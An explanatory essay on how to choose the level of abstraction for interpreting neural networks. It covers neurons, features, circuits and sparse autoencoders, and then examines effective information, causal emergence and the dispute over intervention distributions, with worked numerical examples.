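# Is there a principled way to choose the right level of abstraction for interpreting neural networks?

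## Neurons, features and circuits as levels of description

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers break the network into parts and try to work out what each part does, so they must first decide what the parts are. They can describe the same network in terms of neurons, features (properties of the input that the network represents), or circuits (groups of neurons or features that together carry out one piece of the computation). Each is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables for explaining how a system works.

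Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers typically choose a level of description arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it. The wrong choice can make a study uninformative. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying single neurons will reveal little if the network stores its information in directions that span multiple neurons. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), who review the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count how to correctly split a network into basic units among the field's central unsolved problems.

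### Neurons and their several meanings

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights learned in training, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form its activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, a number that is high for some inputs and low for others.

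InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is a good running example because researchers have studied it closely. Its classes include about a hundred kinds of dog, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in it that responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle. They checked this by generating images that maximize the neuron's activation and by collecting photographs that activate it strongly. At the level of neurons, the description is that a high activation means the picture probably contains a dog's head.

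Many neurons are harder to interpret. Another neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, but not to anything these have in common. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make computations hard to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the link between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

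The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car-detecting neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has a single number h to store whether a picture contains a dog and whether it contains a car. Let h be 1 for a dog, −1 for a car and 0 for neither. A later layer reads "dog" off the positive part of h and "car" off the negative part. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0. If each appears independently in one picture in a hundred, both appear in one in ten thousand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*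 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case and shows that the nonlinear reading is essential. A purely linear reading of h never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are. With two numbers, a layer can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart, and the reading is exact whenever only one feature is active.

Training can produce such arrangements by itself. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, but when they were sparse, meaning seldom active, it represented more than two, along directions that weren't all perpendicular.

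Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored on one neuron each and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still at right angles and the layer holds no more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, and also require that a single decoder can read the features back. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. So even a network without superposition can predict better when its neurons respond to several features.

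### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A feature is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one coordinate. The definition of a feature is not fully settled, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against committing to one too early.

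Nobody hands the researcher a list of a trained network's features. The usual tool for getting one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is a non-negative number measuring how active that feature is on this input. Training penalises both the gap between the sum and x and the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once. The network does not determine how many features the dictionary, or set of features, should have, so the researcher has to choose. Bricken and colleagues described a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 features, but they also trained dictionaries with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072.

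A circuit is a set of connected neurons, features or attention heads that carries out a sub-computation. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Olah and colleagues traced the circuit behind the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1, which spans four layers. For three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Then it joins them in neurons that respond to either. The circuit shows how the network comes to disregard which way the dog is facing, which the dog-head neuron alone does not.

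Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied SAEs to the middle layers of the same network. In that account, a feature for left-facing animals and a feature for right-facing animals both feed a feature for animals' faces. The face feature then feeds a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two features for dogs' legs. Both circuits combine the left-facing and right-facing cases, but they use different variables and divide the computation differently. Neither study gives a rule for choosing between the two accounts.

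Neurons, features and circuits do not quite form a scale from fine to coarse. Going from 512 neurons to 4,096 features increases the number of variables, and a circuit can consist of either neurons or features. Theories in which a higher level groups together the states of a lower one therefore need some extra work before they apply here.

### Observation, intervention and information

Observing a network means recording what happens inside it as it runs on ordinary inputs. Intervening means setting a variable to a value from outside, written do(X = x), and letting the rest of the network compute its values as usual. For example, an image network might have a fur neuron and a snout neuron in the same layer. Both have high activations when the image shows a dog, so an observer can predict one from the other. But setting the fur neuron high on a picture of an empty road does not change the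 snout neuron's activation, because neither neuron feeds into the other.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same distinction for language models that refuse some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be read from the layer. To learn whether the layer affects refusal, one has to replace its activations and observe the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the standard measure, the indirect effect, which is the value of some output on a normal run minus its value on the same input after do(z = z₂), which sets the part under test, z, to z₂. For example, one could set the dog-head neuron to zero and measure how far the probability of the label "beagle" falls.

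The causal measures discussed below also use two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y after learning X. If Y is a noisy copy of a fair coin X, wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A perfect copy would give 1 bit and an unrelated coin 0.

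Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which of two variables causes the other, or whether either does. The fur neuron and the snout neuron have high mutual information on ordinary photographs. If a coin flip sets the fur neuron instead, the mutual information between that setting and the snout neuron drops to zero, because the fur neuron does not affect the snout neuron. Mutual information therefore measures causal influence when it is computed under interventions. Effective information, the first criterion discussed below, is a measure of this kind.

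### Four demands on a criterion

A network's weights are a complete account of it. From the weights and an input, one can compute every activation, the output, and the result of any intervention on any neuron. Features and circuits add no facts to this account, so any value they have must come from something else.

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall that neuroscientists mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. The comparison with neural networks is inexact, because a wiring map leaves out a lot about how living neurons work, whereas a network's weights leave out nothing. If anything, this makes the problem starker, since a researcher can have every weight in InceptionV1 and still not know why it classified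 a picture as a beagle.

A higher-level description might be a real improvement, or it might only be easier for people to understand. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and they take no side. A principled criterion would help settle this question, and we can reasonably expect it to meet four requirements.

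A principled choice of level should depend on the network and not on the analyst, which is hard to achieve. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mostly split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty that enforces sparsity, the leftover feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, so what the neuron appeared to contain depended partly on a setting the researcher chose. The choice of coordinates can cause a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues note that one can scramble the coordinates of a language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow. The model computes exactly what it did before, but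 every coordinate now means something else. A principled criterion should therefore pick the same level before and after such a change.

The right level of description can depend on the question without depending on who asks it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis to test, and that the right choice depends partly on the phenomenon to be explained. That seems fair, since two people who ask the same question about the same network should still get the same answer.

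A criterion should also pick out one level, or at most a few. Mueller and colleagues note that a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons and infinitely many directions, so a test that most of these pass would not narrow the choice. Requiring a single level may be too strict, though, since Hu and colleagues allow that several levels can capture different parts of one mechanism.

The chosen description should predict what interventions do. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likewise treats the usefulness of any decomposition into features as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. Predicting interventions requires much more than showing that a part matters. Hu and colleagues stress that when researchers disable an attention head, later components partly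 make up for the loss, so the raw effect combines the head's own role with the response of later components. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "the activations carry some information about this property" up to an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to, and the standard described here is close to the top.

Finally, the criterion has to be computable in practice. A single layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, far too many to check. Working with directions is also hard. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering sparse features exactly is NP-hard even when their directions are known, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers normally approximate instead, but approximations have settings, and choosing them can make the result depend on the analyst again, which the criterion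 was supposed to prevent.

The sections that follow test each proposed criterion against these four demands, beginning with effective information.

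## Effective information and why a coarser description can score higher

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause to each of its possible states equally often. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, trace the measure to Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, who wanted to measure how strongly one part of a system acts on another. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, computed EI for small simulated systems at many levels of description. In some of these systems, a coarse description scored higher than the finest one, which they call causal emergence. They hold that the description with the highest EI is the best one for characterizing and predicting the system, which would mean that a level can be chosen by calculation.

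A state is a complete setting of the variables a description uses. Four on-off neurons, for example, have 16 states. EI is calculated from the transition matrix alone, which has one row for each state. Each row lists the probabilities of every possible next state after an experimenter puts the system in that row's state.

### How to compute it

Hoel's *a primer on causal emergence* uses the example of a light switch with a faulty bulb. When the switch is up, the bulb flickers and is on 80% of the time. When the switch is down, the bulb is always off.

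To find the EI, toss a fair coin to set the switch, so that up and down each have probability 1/2. Then record the effects. The bulb is on 40% of the time and off 60%, which is the average of the matrix's two rows, (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). Finally, take the mutual information between switch and bulb. Someone who cannot see the switch has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the bulb. Learning that the switch is up leaves 0.72 bits and learning that it is down leaves none, so 0.36 bits remain on average. EI is 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. A bulb that never flickered would give 1 bit. For any transition matrix,

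EI = H(mean row) − average of H(row)

An equivalent formula shows how much each state contributes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures in bits how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q, and it is zero when the two are identical. EI is the average divergence of the rows from the mean row:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(row i ‖ mean row)

where n is the number of states. For the faulty bulb, the "up" row diverges from the mean row by 0.48 bits and the "down" row by 0.74, and the average is again 0.61. Hoel and colleagues call each of these divergences the effect information of a state. It is the difference that setting the state makes to what happens next. If all the rows are the same, no intervention makes any difference and EI is zero.

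EI uses equal probabilities for the same reason that medical trials assign treatments at random. Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, points out that how often people use a light switch doesn't affect whether it controls the light. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, adds that equal weights make EI depend only on the transition matrix, not on the inputs the system usually receives. Critics dispute this choice, for reasons discussed below.

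### Determinism, degeneracy and size

EI can be low because causes have unreliable effects or because different causes have the same effect. Two coefficients, each between 0 and 1, separate these cases:

determinism = 1 − (average of H(row)) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(mean row) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain successor and 0 when every successor is random. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally common overall and 1 when every state leads to the same one. Their difference is the effectiveness, which is also EI divided by its largest possible value:

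effectiveness = determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ n

A few systems with four states show how the coefficients behave.

| What the four states do | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Each leads to a random state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All lead to the same state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three move at random among themselves, the fourth stays put | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
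| Three lead to one of their number, the fourth stays put | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The last two systems have the same EI for different reasons. In one, noise hides the effect of choosing among the three states. The other has no noise, but all three states lead to the same next state.

Hoel (2017) describes degeneracy as convergence that is not due to noise, but the formula does not fully separate convergence from noise. The faulty bulb has a determinism of 0.64 and a degeneracy of 0.03, and the degeneracy comes entirely from the flicker, which makes "off" slightly more common than "on".

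EI equals effectiveness times log₂ n, so it also depends on the number of states, n. Hoel compares an ordinary switch with a dial that has 256 positions and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Hoel counts this dependence on the number of states as a merit, since the dial gives much finer control. A coarser description has fewer states, so it can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness rises enough to make up for the smaller log₂ n.

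### Building the coarser description

A coarse-graining assigns every microstate to one macrostate. To score it, one needs a transition matrix for the macrostates, and Hoel and colleagues derive this from the microscale matrix without adding anything. To set the system to macrostate A, the experimenter sets it to each of A's microstates equally often and averages the results. The probability of reaching macrostate B is then the total probability of reaching any of B's microstates:

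P(B | do(A)) = (1/|A|) Σ T(i, j), summed over every i in A and every j in B

Here |A| is the number of microstates in A, and T(i, j) is the microscale probability of going from i to j. The EI of the new matrix is computed as before, with every macrostate set equally often. Causal emergence is the EI of the macro description minus the EI of the microscale. If no coarse-graining gives a positive difference, the result is called causal reduction, and the finest description is preferred.

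They also split the difference into two terms. With n for the number of microstates and m for the number of macrostates,

gain from effectiveness = (macro effectiveness − micro effectiveness) × log₂ m

loss from size = micro effectiveness × (log₂ n − log₂ m)

Emergence occurs when the gain exceeds the loss. A macro description cannot have higher EI than the microscale if the microscale is at least as effective, or if the microscale's EI is above log₂ m, the maximum for m macrostates.

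The remaining step is to search for the coarse-graining with the highest EI. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) gives 15 ways to partition four states and 4,140 ways to partition eight. Four on-off neurons have 16 states, which can be partitioned in more than ten billion ways.

Hoel and colleagues do not allow all of these. In the 2013 paper they group elements, such as logic gates, and the macro description must not depend on which element is which. With two on-off elements, this rule allows merging 00, 01 and 10 into "off" and leaving 11 as "on", but not grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, because that requires telling the first element from the second. Hoel's later examples drop the elements and merge states directly. Which groupings the theory should permit is discussed below.

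### Seven noisy states and a stable one

Hoel (2017) illustrates causal emergence with a system of eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. If it is in the eighth state, it stays there.

At the microscale, the experimenter sets each of the eight states with probability 1/8. Each of the first seven states then occurs as an effect with probability 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, and so does the eighth. The mean row is therefore uniform and has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The seven noisy rows each have an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, and the eighth row has none. So

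EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits

The effective information is 0.54 bits (the paper gives 0.55). Degeneracy is zero and determinism is 0.18, so effectiveness is also 0.18. In the row-by-row formula, each of the seven noisy rows diverges from the mean row by log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, while the eighth diverges by 3 bits and accounts for over two thirds of the score.

We can merge the seven noisy states into a macrostate A and call the eighth state B. The system never leaves the macrostate it starts in, so the macro transition matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), effectiveness is 1, and EI is 1 bit. The coarse description gains 0.82 bits from higher effectiveness and loses 0.36 bits from having fewer states, which leaves about 0.46 bits of causal emergence.

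Other groupings of the same eight states score as follows.

| Description | Number of states | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states separate | 8 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Two of the noisy states merged | 7 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| The noisy states in three groups | 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| The noisy states in two groups | 3 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| The noisy states in one group | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| States 1 to 4 together, 5 to 8 together | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

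The last row shows that coarsening alone does not raise the score. Its grouping combines the stable state with three noisy ones, so knowing the current macrostate barely helps predict the next.

The noisy rows are all identical, so an effect shows only whether its cause was the eighth state. EI is therefore the uncertainty about whether the cause was the eighth state before anyone sees the effect. When the experimenter chooses equally among eight settings, the probability that it was is one in eight, and the uncertainty is 0.54 bits. With two settings, the probability is one half, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Each merge in the table raises the score by bringing this probability closer to one half.

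This also explains why the ratio of macro to micro EI can be arbitrarily large. Hoel extends the example to any number of noisy states. With 1,023 of them and one stable state, the microscale's EI is about 0.01 bits, while the macro description's is still 1 bit.

The gain disappears in a variant of the system where four states move at random among themselves and the other four do the same. Merging each set of four seems as sensible as merging the seven, and it removes as much noise of the same kind. But the microscale already scores 1 bit, because its states are split evenly between the two sets, and the macro description also scores 1 bit. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, calls this failure to detect emergence counterintuitive, and it is one reason for the revised theory discussed below.

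The merged states in the original example are interchangeable, but a coarser description can also score higher when they are not. In another of Hoel's eight-state systems, the seven noisy states still move only among themselves, but each has its own transition probabilities. The microscale scores 0.81 bits, since it now matters slightly which of the seven the experimenter sets. The best coarse-graining still merges all seven and scores 1 bit. This description discards real differences between the states, so it would not suit a researcher who wants to study them.

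### Emergence without noise

Hoel and colleagues show that a deterministic system, which has no random transitions, can also score higher at a coarser level, provided that it is degenerate. This result is relevant to trained networks because their activations follow exactly from their input and weights.

Their example has six AND gates arranged as three pairs in a ring. An AND gate turns on only if both of its inputs were on, and both gates in a pair take their inputs from the two gates of the preceding pair. If the experimenter sets all 64 states equally often, both gates in a given pair are on one time in four, so the next pair also turns on one time in four. This gives each pair an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the three pairs together an EI of 2.43 bits. The coarser description treats each pair as a single element that is "on" when both gates are on and "off" otherwise. Each element copies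 the one before it, so with eight equally likely macrostates EI is 3 bits. Determinism is 1 in both descriptions, so the whole improvement comes from degeneracy falling from 0.6 to 0.

Trained networks contain this kind of convergence. In InceptionV1, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads join in neurons that respond to either, so different earlier states lead to similar later ones. This degeneracy is the natural place to look for causal emergence in a network.

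In other examples from the 2013 paper, noise contributes to the gain from coarser descriptions. Four AND gates that sometimes misfire have an EI of 1.15 bits, and grouping them into two pairs raises it to 1.55. About nine tenths of the gain in effectiveness comes from higher determinism. The choice of macrostates matters as much as the choice of pairs. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, assigning the same gates' states to macrostates differently lowers EI to 0.18 bits.

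The largest gain comes from a model with nine neuron-like elements in three groups. The elements fire spontaneously at different rates, and each responds to bursts of activity from the other groups over two time steps. The system has an EI of 0.59 bits when described element by element. When Hoel and colleagues instead describe each group as inhibited, receptive or bursting, and merge every two time steps into one, EI rises to 3.51 bits. Because they built the system so that activity in whole groups would matter, the result shows that EI can find a level of organization that is already present. It provides little evidence about how often such levels occur in systems that weren't designed to have them.

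At the other extreme, some systems send every state to a different next state. They already have an effectiveness of 1, so merging any states lowers their EI. This raises a difficulty for causal emergence as a claim about nature, and Walker (2016), in a commentary printed with the 2013 paper, asks whether it can hold at the deepest level of physics, where the known laws are reversible and keep distinct states distinct. Hoel (2017) treats this as an open question and replies that the theory would still help with systems that are exposed to outside noise or whose lowest level is unknown. A neural network on a computer meets neither condition, but it isn't reversible either. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so different states converge even at the finest level.

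### Macrostates as error-correcting codes

The theory's defenders argue that a macro description identifies interventions whose effects are more reliable, rather than summarizing the microscale's causal information. This is their answer to the objection that a summary cannot contain more information than the thing it summarizes.

The argument starts from multiple realizability, the fact that many different microstates can make up the same macrostate. Hoel (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the air molecules were sufficient to produce that reading but not necessary, since countless other arrangements would have produced it too. The room's temperature was necessary. Similarly, a signal arriving at a nerve cell is not sufficient to produce any exact movement of ions, because the ions jostle at random, but it can be sufficient to make the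 cell fire. In both cases, the relation between cause and effect is weaker in the detailed description than in the coarse one.

Engineers use the same fact when they send messages over noisy lines. A simple code sends 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. If noise flips one digit of 000, the receiver gets 100, 010 or 001 and still reads it as 0. Several strings stand for the same message, so an error that turns one of them into another doesn't change what the receiver reads.

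Hoel (2017) argues that a macrostate works in the same way. The example is the system from the table above in which three states move at random among themselves and the fourth stays put. It can be treated as a communication line in which the sender sets the present state and the receiver reads the next one. A sender who gives each of the four states its own meaning attempts to send 2 bits per transition, but noise destroys 1.19 of them, leaving 0.81. A sender who uses any of the three noisy states for 0 and the stable state for 1 attempts only 1 bit, and all of it arrives. Hoel's 2016 preprint of the same paper compares the two codes on a message of twelve binary digits. The four-state code needs only six transitions but will probably garble the message, while the two-state code needs twelve and makes no errors.

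On this view, the macro description scores higher because it picks out the differences between causes that are preserved in their effects. The microscale fully determines the macro description, which adds no new forces or laws, so the higher score is no more paradoxical than the success of error-correcting codes.

The argument doesn't depend entirely on EI either. Comolatti and Hoel examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Almost all of them combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how far the effect depends on that cause in particular. In a model with 16 microstates and two macrostates, every measure was higher for the macro description under at least some conditions, and EI was the most conservative of them. This is good evidence that causal emergence is not a quirk of one formula. But the test was favourable,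 because the model guarantees a perfectly deterministic macro level whatever happens below it. Comolatti and Hoel also did not search for the best level, which they list as a limitation, so the measures may still disagree about which description is best.

### Causal capacity and channel capacity

The search for the best coarse-graining resembles a standard problem in information theory. A noisy channel has fixed probabilities of turning each input into each output, but the amount of information it carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. Claude Shannon defined the channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

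channel capacity = max I(X; Y), over all input distributions

Hoel (2017) defines the causal capacity of a system analogously. The transition matrix plays the part of the channel, and the intervention distribution plays the part of the input probabilities:

causal capacity = max EI, over the intervention distributions that some permitted description generates

Causal capacity differs from channel capacity because of the restriction at the end of this definition. A coarse-graining into m macrostates gives each macrostate a probability of 1/m and divides it equally among the microstates inside. For the system with seven noisy states, the highest-scoring description sets the system to the stable state half the time and to each noisy state one time in fourteen. Coarse-graining can produce only distributions of this form, so causal capacity can equal channel capacity but never exceed it.

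In that system the two are equal. An effect reveals the answer to at most one yes-or-no question about its cause, so no input distribution can convey more than 1 bit. The coarse-graining reaches this limit, so none of the other 4,139 partitions does better.

The channel capacity can exceed the best coarse-graining's score when the seven noisy states have different transition probabilities. The best coarse-graining still scores 1 bit. But a sender who uses the stable state 45% of the time and divides the other 55% equally among the seven noisy states, keeping them distinct, can transmit about 1.16 bits, so the channel capacity is at least that high. No coarse-graining can match this distribution. One that keeps the seven states separate must give them seven eighths of the interventions, and one that merges them loses the differences that carry the extra information.

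Hoel also considers simplifying a description by leaving some states out, holding an element fixed as a background condition, or letting an element vary without including it in the model. In one example, six of a system's eight states lead to a completely random next state, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model that includes only the two stable states has 1 bit. In a larger simulated system, the highest EI came closer to the channel capacity as Hoel allowed more kinds of simplification.

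Hoel declines to say which simplifications are legitimate, and this weakens the criterion. Causal capacity depends on which descriptions are permitted, so two researchers who permit different ones can disagree about which description of the same system scores highest. Leaving out the six random states also changes what is being modeled, because the resulting model omits most of what the system can do.

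In each of these examples, effective information rises because the intervention distribution changes with the description. Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that a macrostate's probability should be the sum of its microstates' probabilities, which would keep one distribution for all levels.

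## How the score depends on the choice of interventions

Aaronson's objection concerns how the experimenter sets the system's state when scoring each description. In the eight-state example, seven noisy states form macrostate A and one stable state forms macrostate B. To score the microscale, the experimenter sets each state equally often, which puts the system in A seven times in eight. To score the macro description, the experimenter sets A and B equally often. The two scores come from different experiments, so the gap between them may be due more to the experiments than to the descriptions.

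### Running the same experiment at both levels

A simple check is to run only the first experiment and record its results in terms of A and B. The transitions stay the same, since A always leads to A and B always leads to B. But the mean row is now (7/8, 1/8) instead of (1/2, 1/2), and its entropy is

(7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

The two macro rows have zero entropy, so with weights of 7/8 on A and 1/8 on B, the macro description scores 0.54 bits, exactly as much as the microscale. The whole increase to 1 bit came from changing those weights to 1/2 and 1/2.

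This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It says that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another variable. Let X be the present microstate and Y the next one, and let U and V be the macrostates they belong to. Then

I(U; V) ≤ I(X; Y)

The reason is that anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the other way round. Applying the chain rule for mutual information twice gives the exact loss:

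I(X; Y) − I(U; V) = I(X; Y | U) + I(U; Y | V)

The first term on the right is the information that the exact present state adds about the next state once we know the present macrostate. The second is the information that the exact next state adds about the present macrostate once we know the next macrostate. Neither term can be negative, so merging states never raises mutual information. In the eight-state system, both terms are zero.

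The inequality assumes that the probability of a macrostate is the sum of its microstates' probabilities. EI drops this assumption and gives each of m macrostates a probability of 1/m, however many microstates it contains. The macro transition matrix itself is not in dispute. Uniform interventions on the microstates already give equal weight to the members of a macrostate, just as Hoel's averaging rule does, so only the weights on the rows differ. This means that

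causal emergence = gain from reweighting − loss from merging

where the gain is the rise in the macro score when the weights change from the sums of the micro probabilities to 1/m each. If all macrostates contain the same number of microstates, the two sets of weights coincide and EI cannot rise. That is why the system with two sets of four noisy states showed no emergence.

The table gives scores for three of the earlier systems under both kinds of experiment. "Micro-uniform" means the experimenter sets every microstate equally often. "Macro-uniform" means the experimenter sets every macrostate equally often and picks one of its microstates at random.

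| System | Interventions | Micro score (bits) | Macro score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven identical noisy states and a stable one | Micro-uniform | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Seven identical noisy states and a stable one | Macro-uniform | 1 | 1 |
| Seven different noisy states and a stable one | Micro-uniform | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Seven different noisy states and a stable one | Macro-uniform | 1.15 | 1 |
| Six AND gates in a ring | Micro-uniform | 2.43 | 2.43 |
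| Six AND gates in a ring | Macro-uniform | 3 | 3 |

Within a row, the macro description never scores higher than the micro one. Hoel compares the micro score in a system's first row with the macro score in its second. For the seven different noisy states, merging lowers the score by 0.27 bits and reweighting raises it by 0.46, for a net 0.19 bits of causal emergence. The ring of AND gates has no noise, but its gain of 0.57 bits also comes entirely from reweighting. The macro experiment turns each pair on half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under uniform interventions on the gates.

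### Channel capacity as a ceiling

The same argument limits how much reweighting can achieve. Setting every macrostate equally often amounts to setting the microstates with some distribution q. Under q, the macro description cannot score higher than the microscale, and the microscale cannot score higher than its channel capacity C:

macro EI = I(U; V) under q ≤ I(X; Y) under q ≤ C

So no coarse-graining can produce more causal emergence than the capacity C minus the microscale's EI. With seven identical noisy states, this limit is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits, and the best coarse-graining reaches it. With seven different noisy states, the capacity is about 1.21 bits and the limit is about 0.4 bits, but the best coarse-graining produces only 0.19 bits.

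Emergence is impossible when uniform interventions on the microstates already reach the capacity. As Hoel points out in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, this happens in symmetric systems, where the rows of the transition matrix are permutations of each other and so are the columns. For example, if each state in a ring stays put 90% of the time and otherwise moves to the next state, the system is noisy, but no coarse-graining has a higher EI. Uniform interventions reach the capacity exactly when every state has the same effect information. Noise and convergence raise the score of a coarser description only if they affect some states more than others, as they do in the eight-state system.

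### Aaronson's objection and Hoel's reply

The dispute began in June 2017, when *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Wolchover, 2017) presented causal emergence to a general audience. Aaronson responded with a version of the eight-state system in which the first seven states all lead to state 1, which removes the noise but leaves both scores unchanged. Aaronson called the result a normalization issue, because Hoel uses a uniform distribution at each level even though the two distributions conflict. Aaronson granted that something in nature might set the macrostates equally often, but said it might just as well set them in any other proportion.

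Aaronson objected to the claim that a macro description contains causal information that the microscale lacks. He did not deny that higher-level explanations are useful or true, such as the explanation that people scratch their noses because they itch.

Hoel answered in the comments under the post and later in *a primer on causal emergence*. One of his answers is that causal emergence, like error-correcting codes, doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. A good code raises the mutual information between sender and receiver by changing the sender's input, whereas the inequality applies to processing a signal that has already arrived. This is correct, so the theory contains no mathematical mistake. But capacity is a property of the channel, which here is the microscale's own transition matrix, so a code only helps the sender use capacity that the microscale already had.

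Hoel's main answer is that each scale needs its own randomized trial. To learn what a light switch does, an experimenter flips it up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's proposal, the experimenter would first have to know how many arrangements of atoms make up each position, then weight the positions accordingly. If "up" had 1,023 arrangements for every one of "down", a switch that worked perfectly would score about 0.01 bits. Hoel describes this as information leaking from the micro model into the macro one. Researchers comparing cancer treatments likewise don't weight each treatment by the number of microscopic states it could involve.

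The primer also gives an example of a four-element system whose macro description covers only three of the elements. Using the same interventions at both levels would leave the fourth element out of the micro experiment too, so the micro description would no longer be complete.

This reply succeeds as an objection to using Aaronson's proposal to measure a single macro relationship. We should be able to find out that a switch controls a light without counting atoms, and 1 bit is a sensible score for a switch that always works.

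The analogy with randomized trials gives much less support to the comparison between levels. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of everything else that could affect the outcome, and it does not require groups of equal size. A trial can give a drug to two patients in three and still estimate the same effect, but EI changes with the proportions in which states are set. The analogy therefore justifies setting states at random, but setting them in equal proportions is an extra assumption, and without it none of the systems above shows causal emergence.

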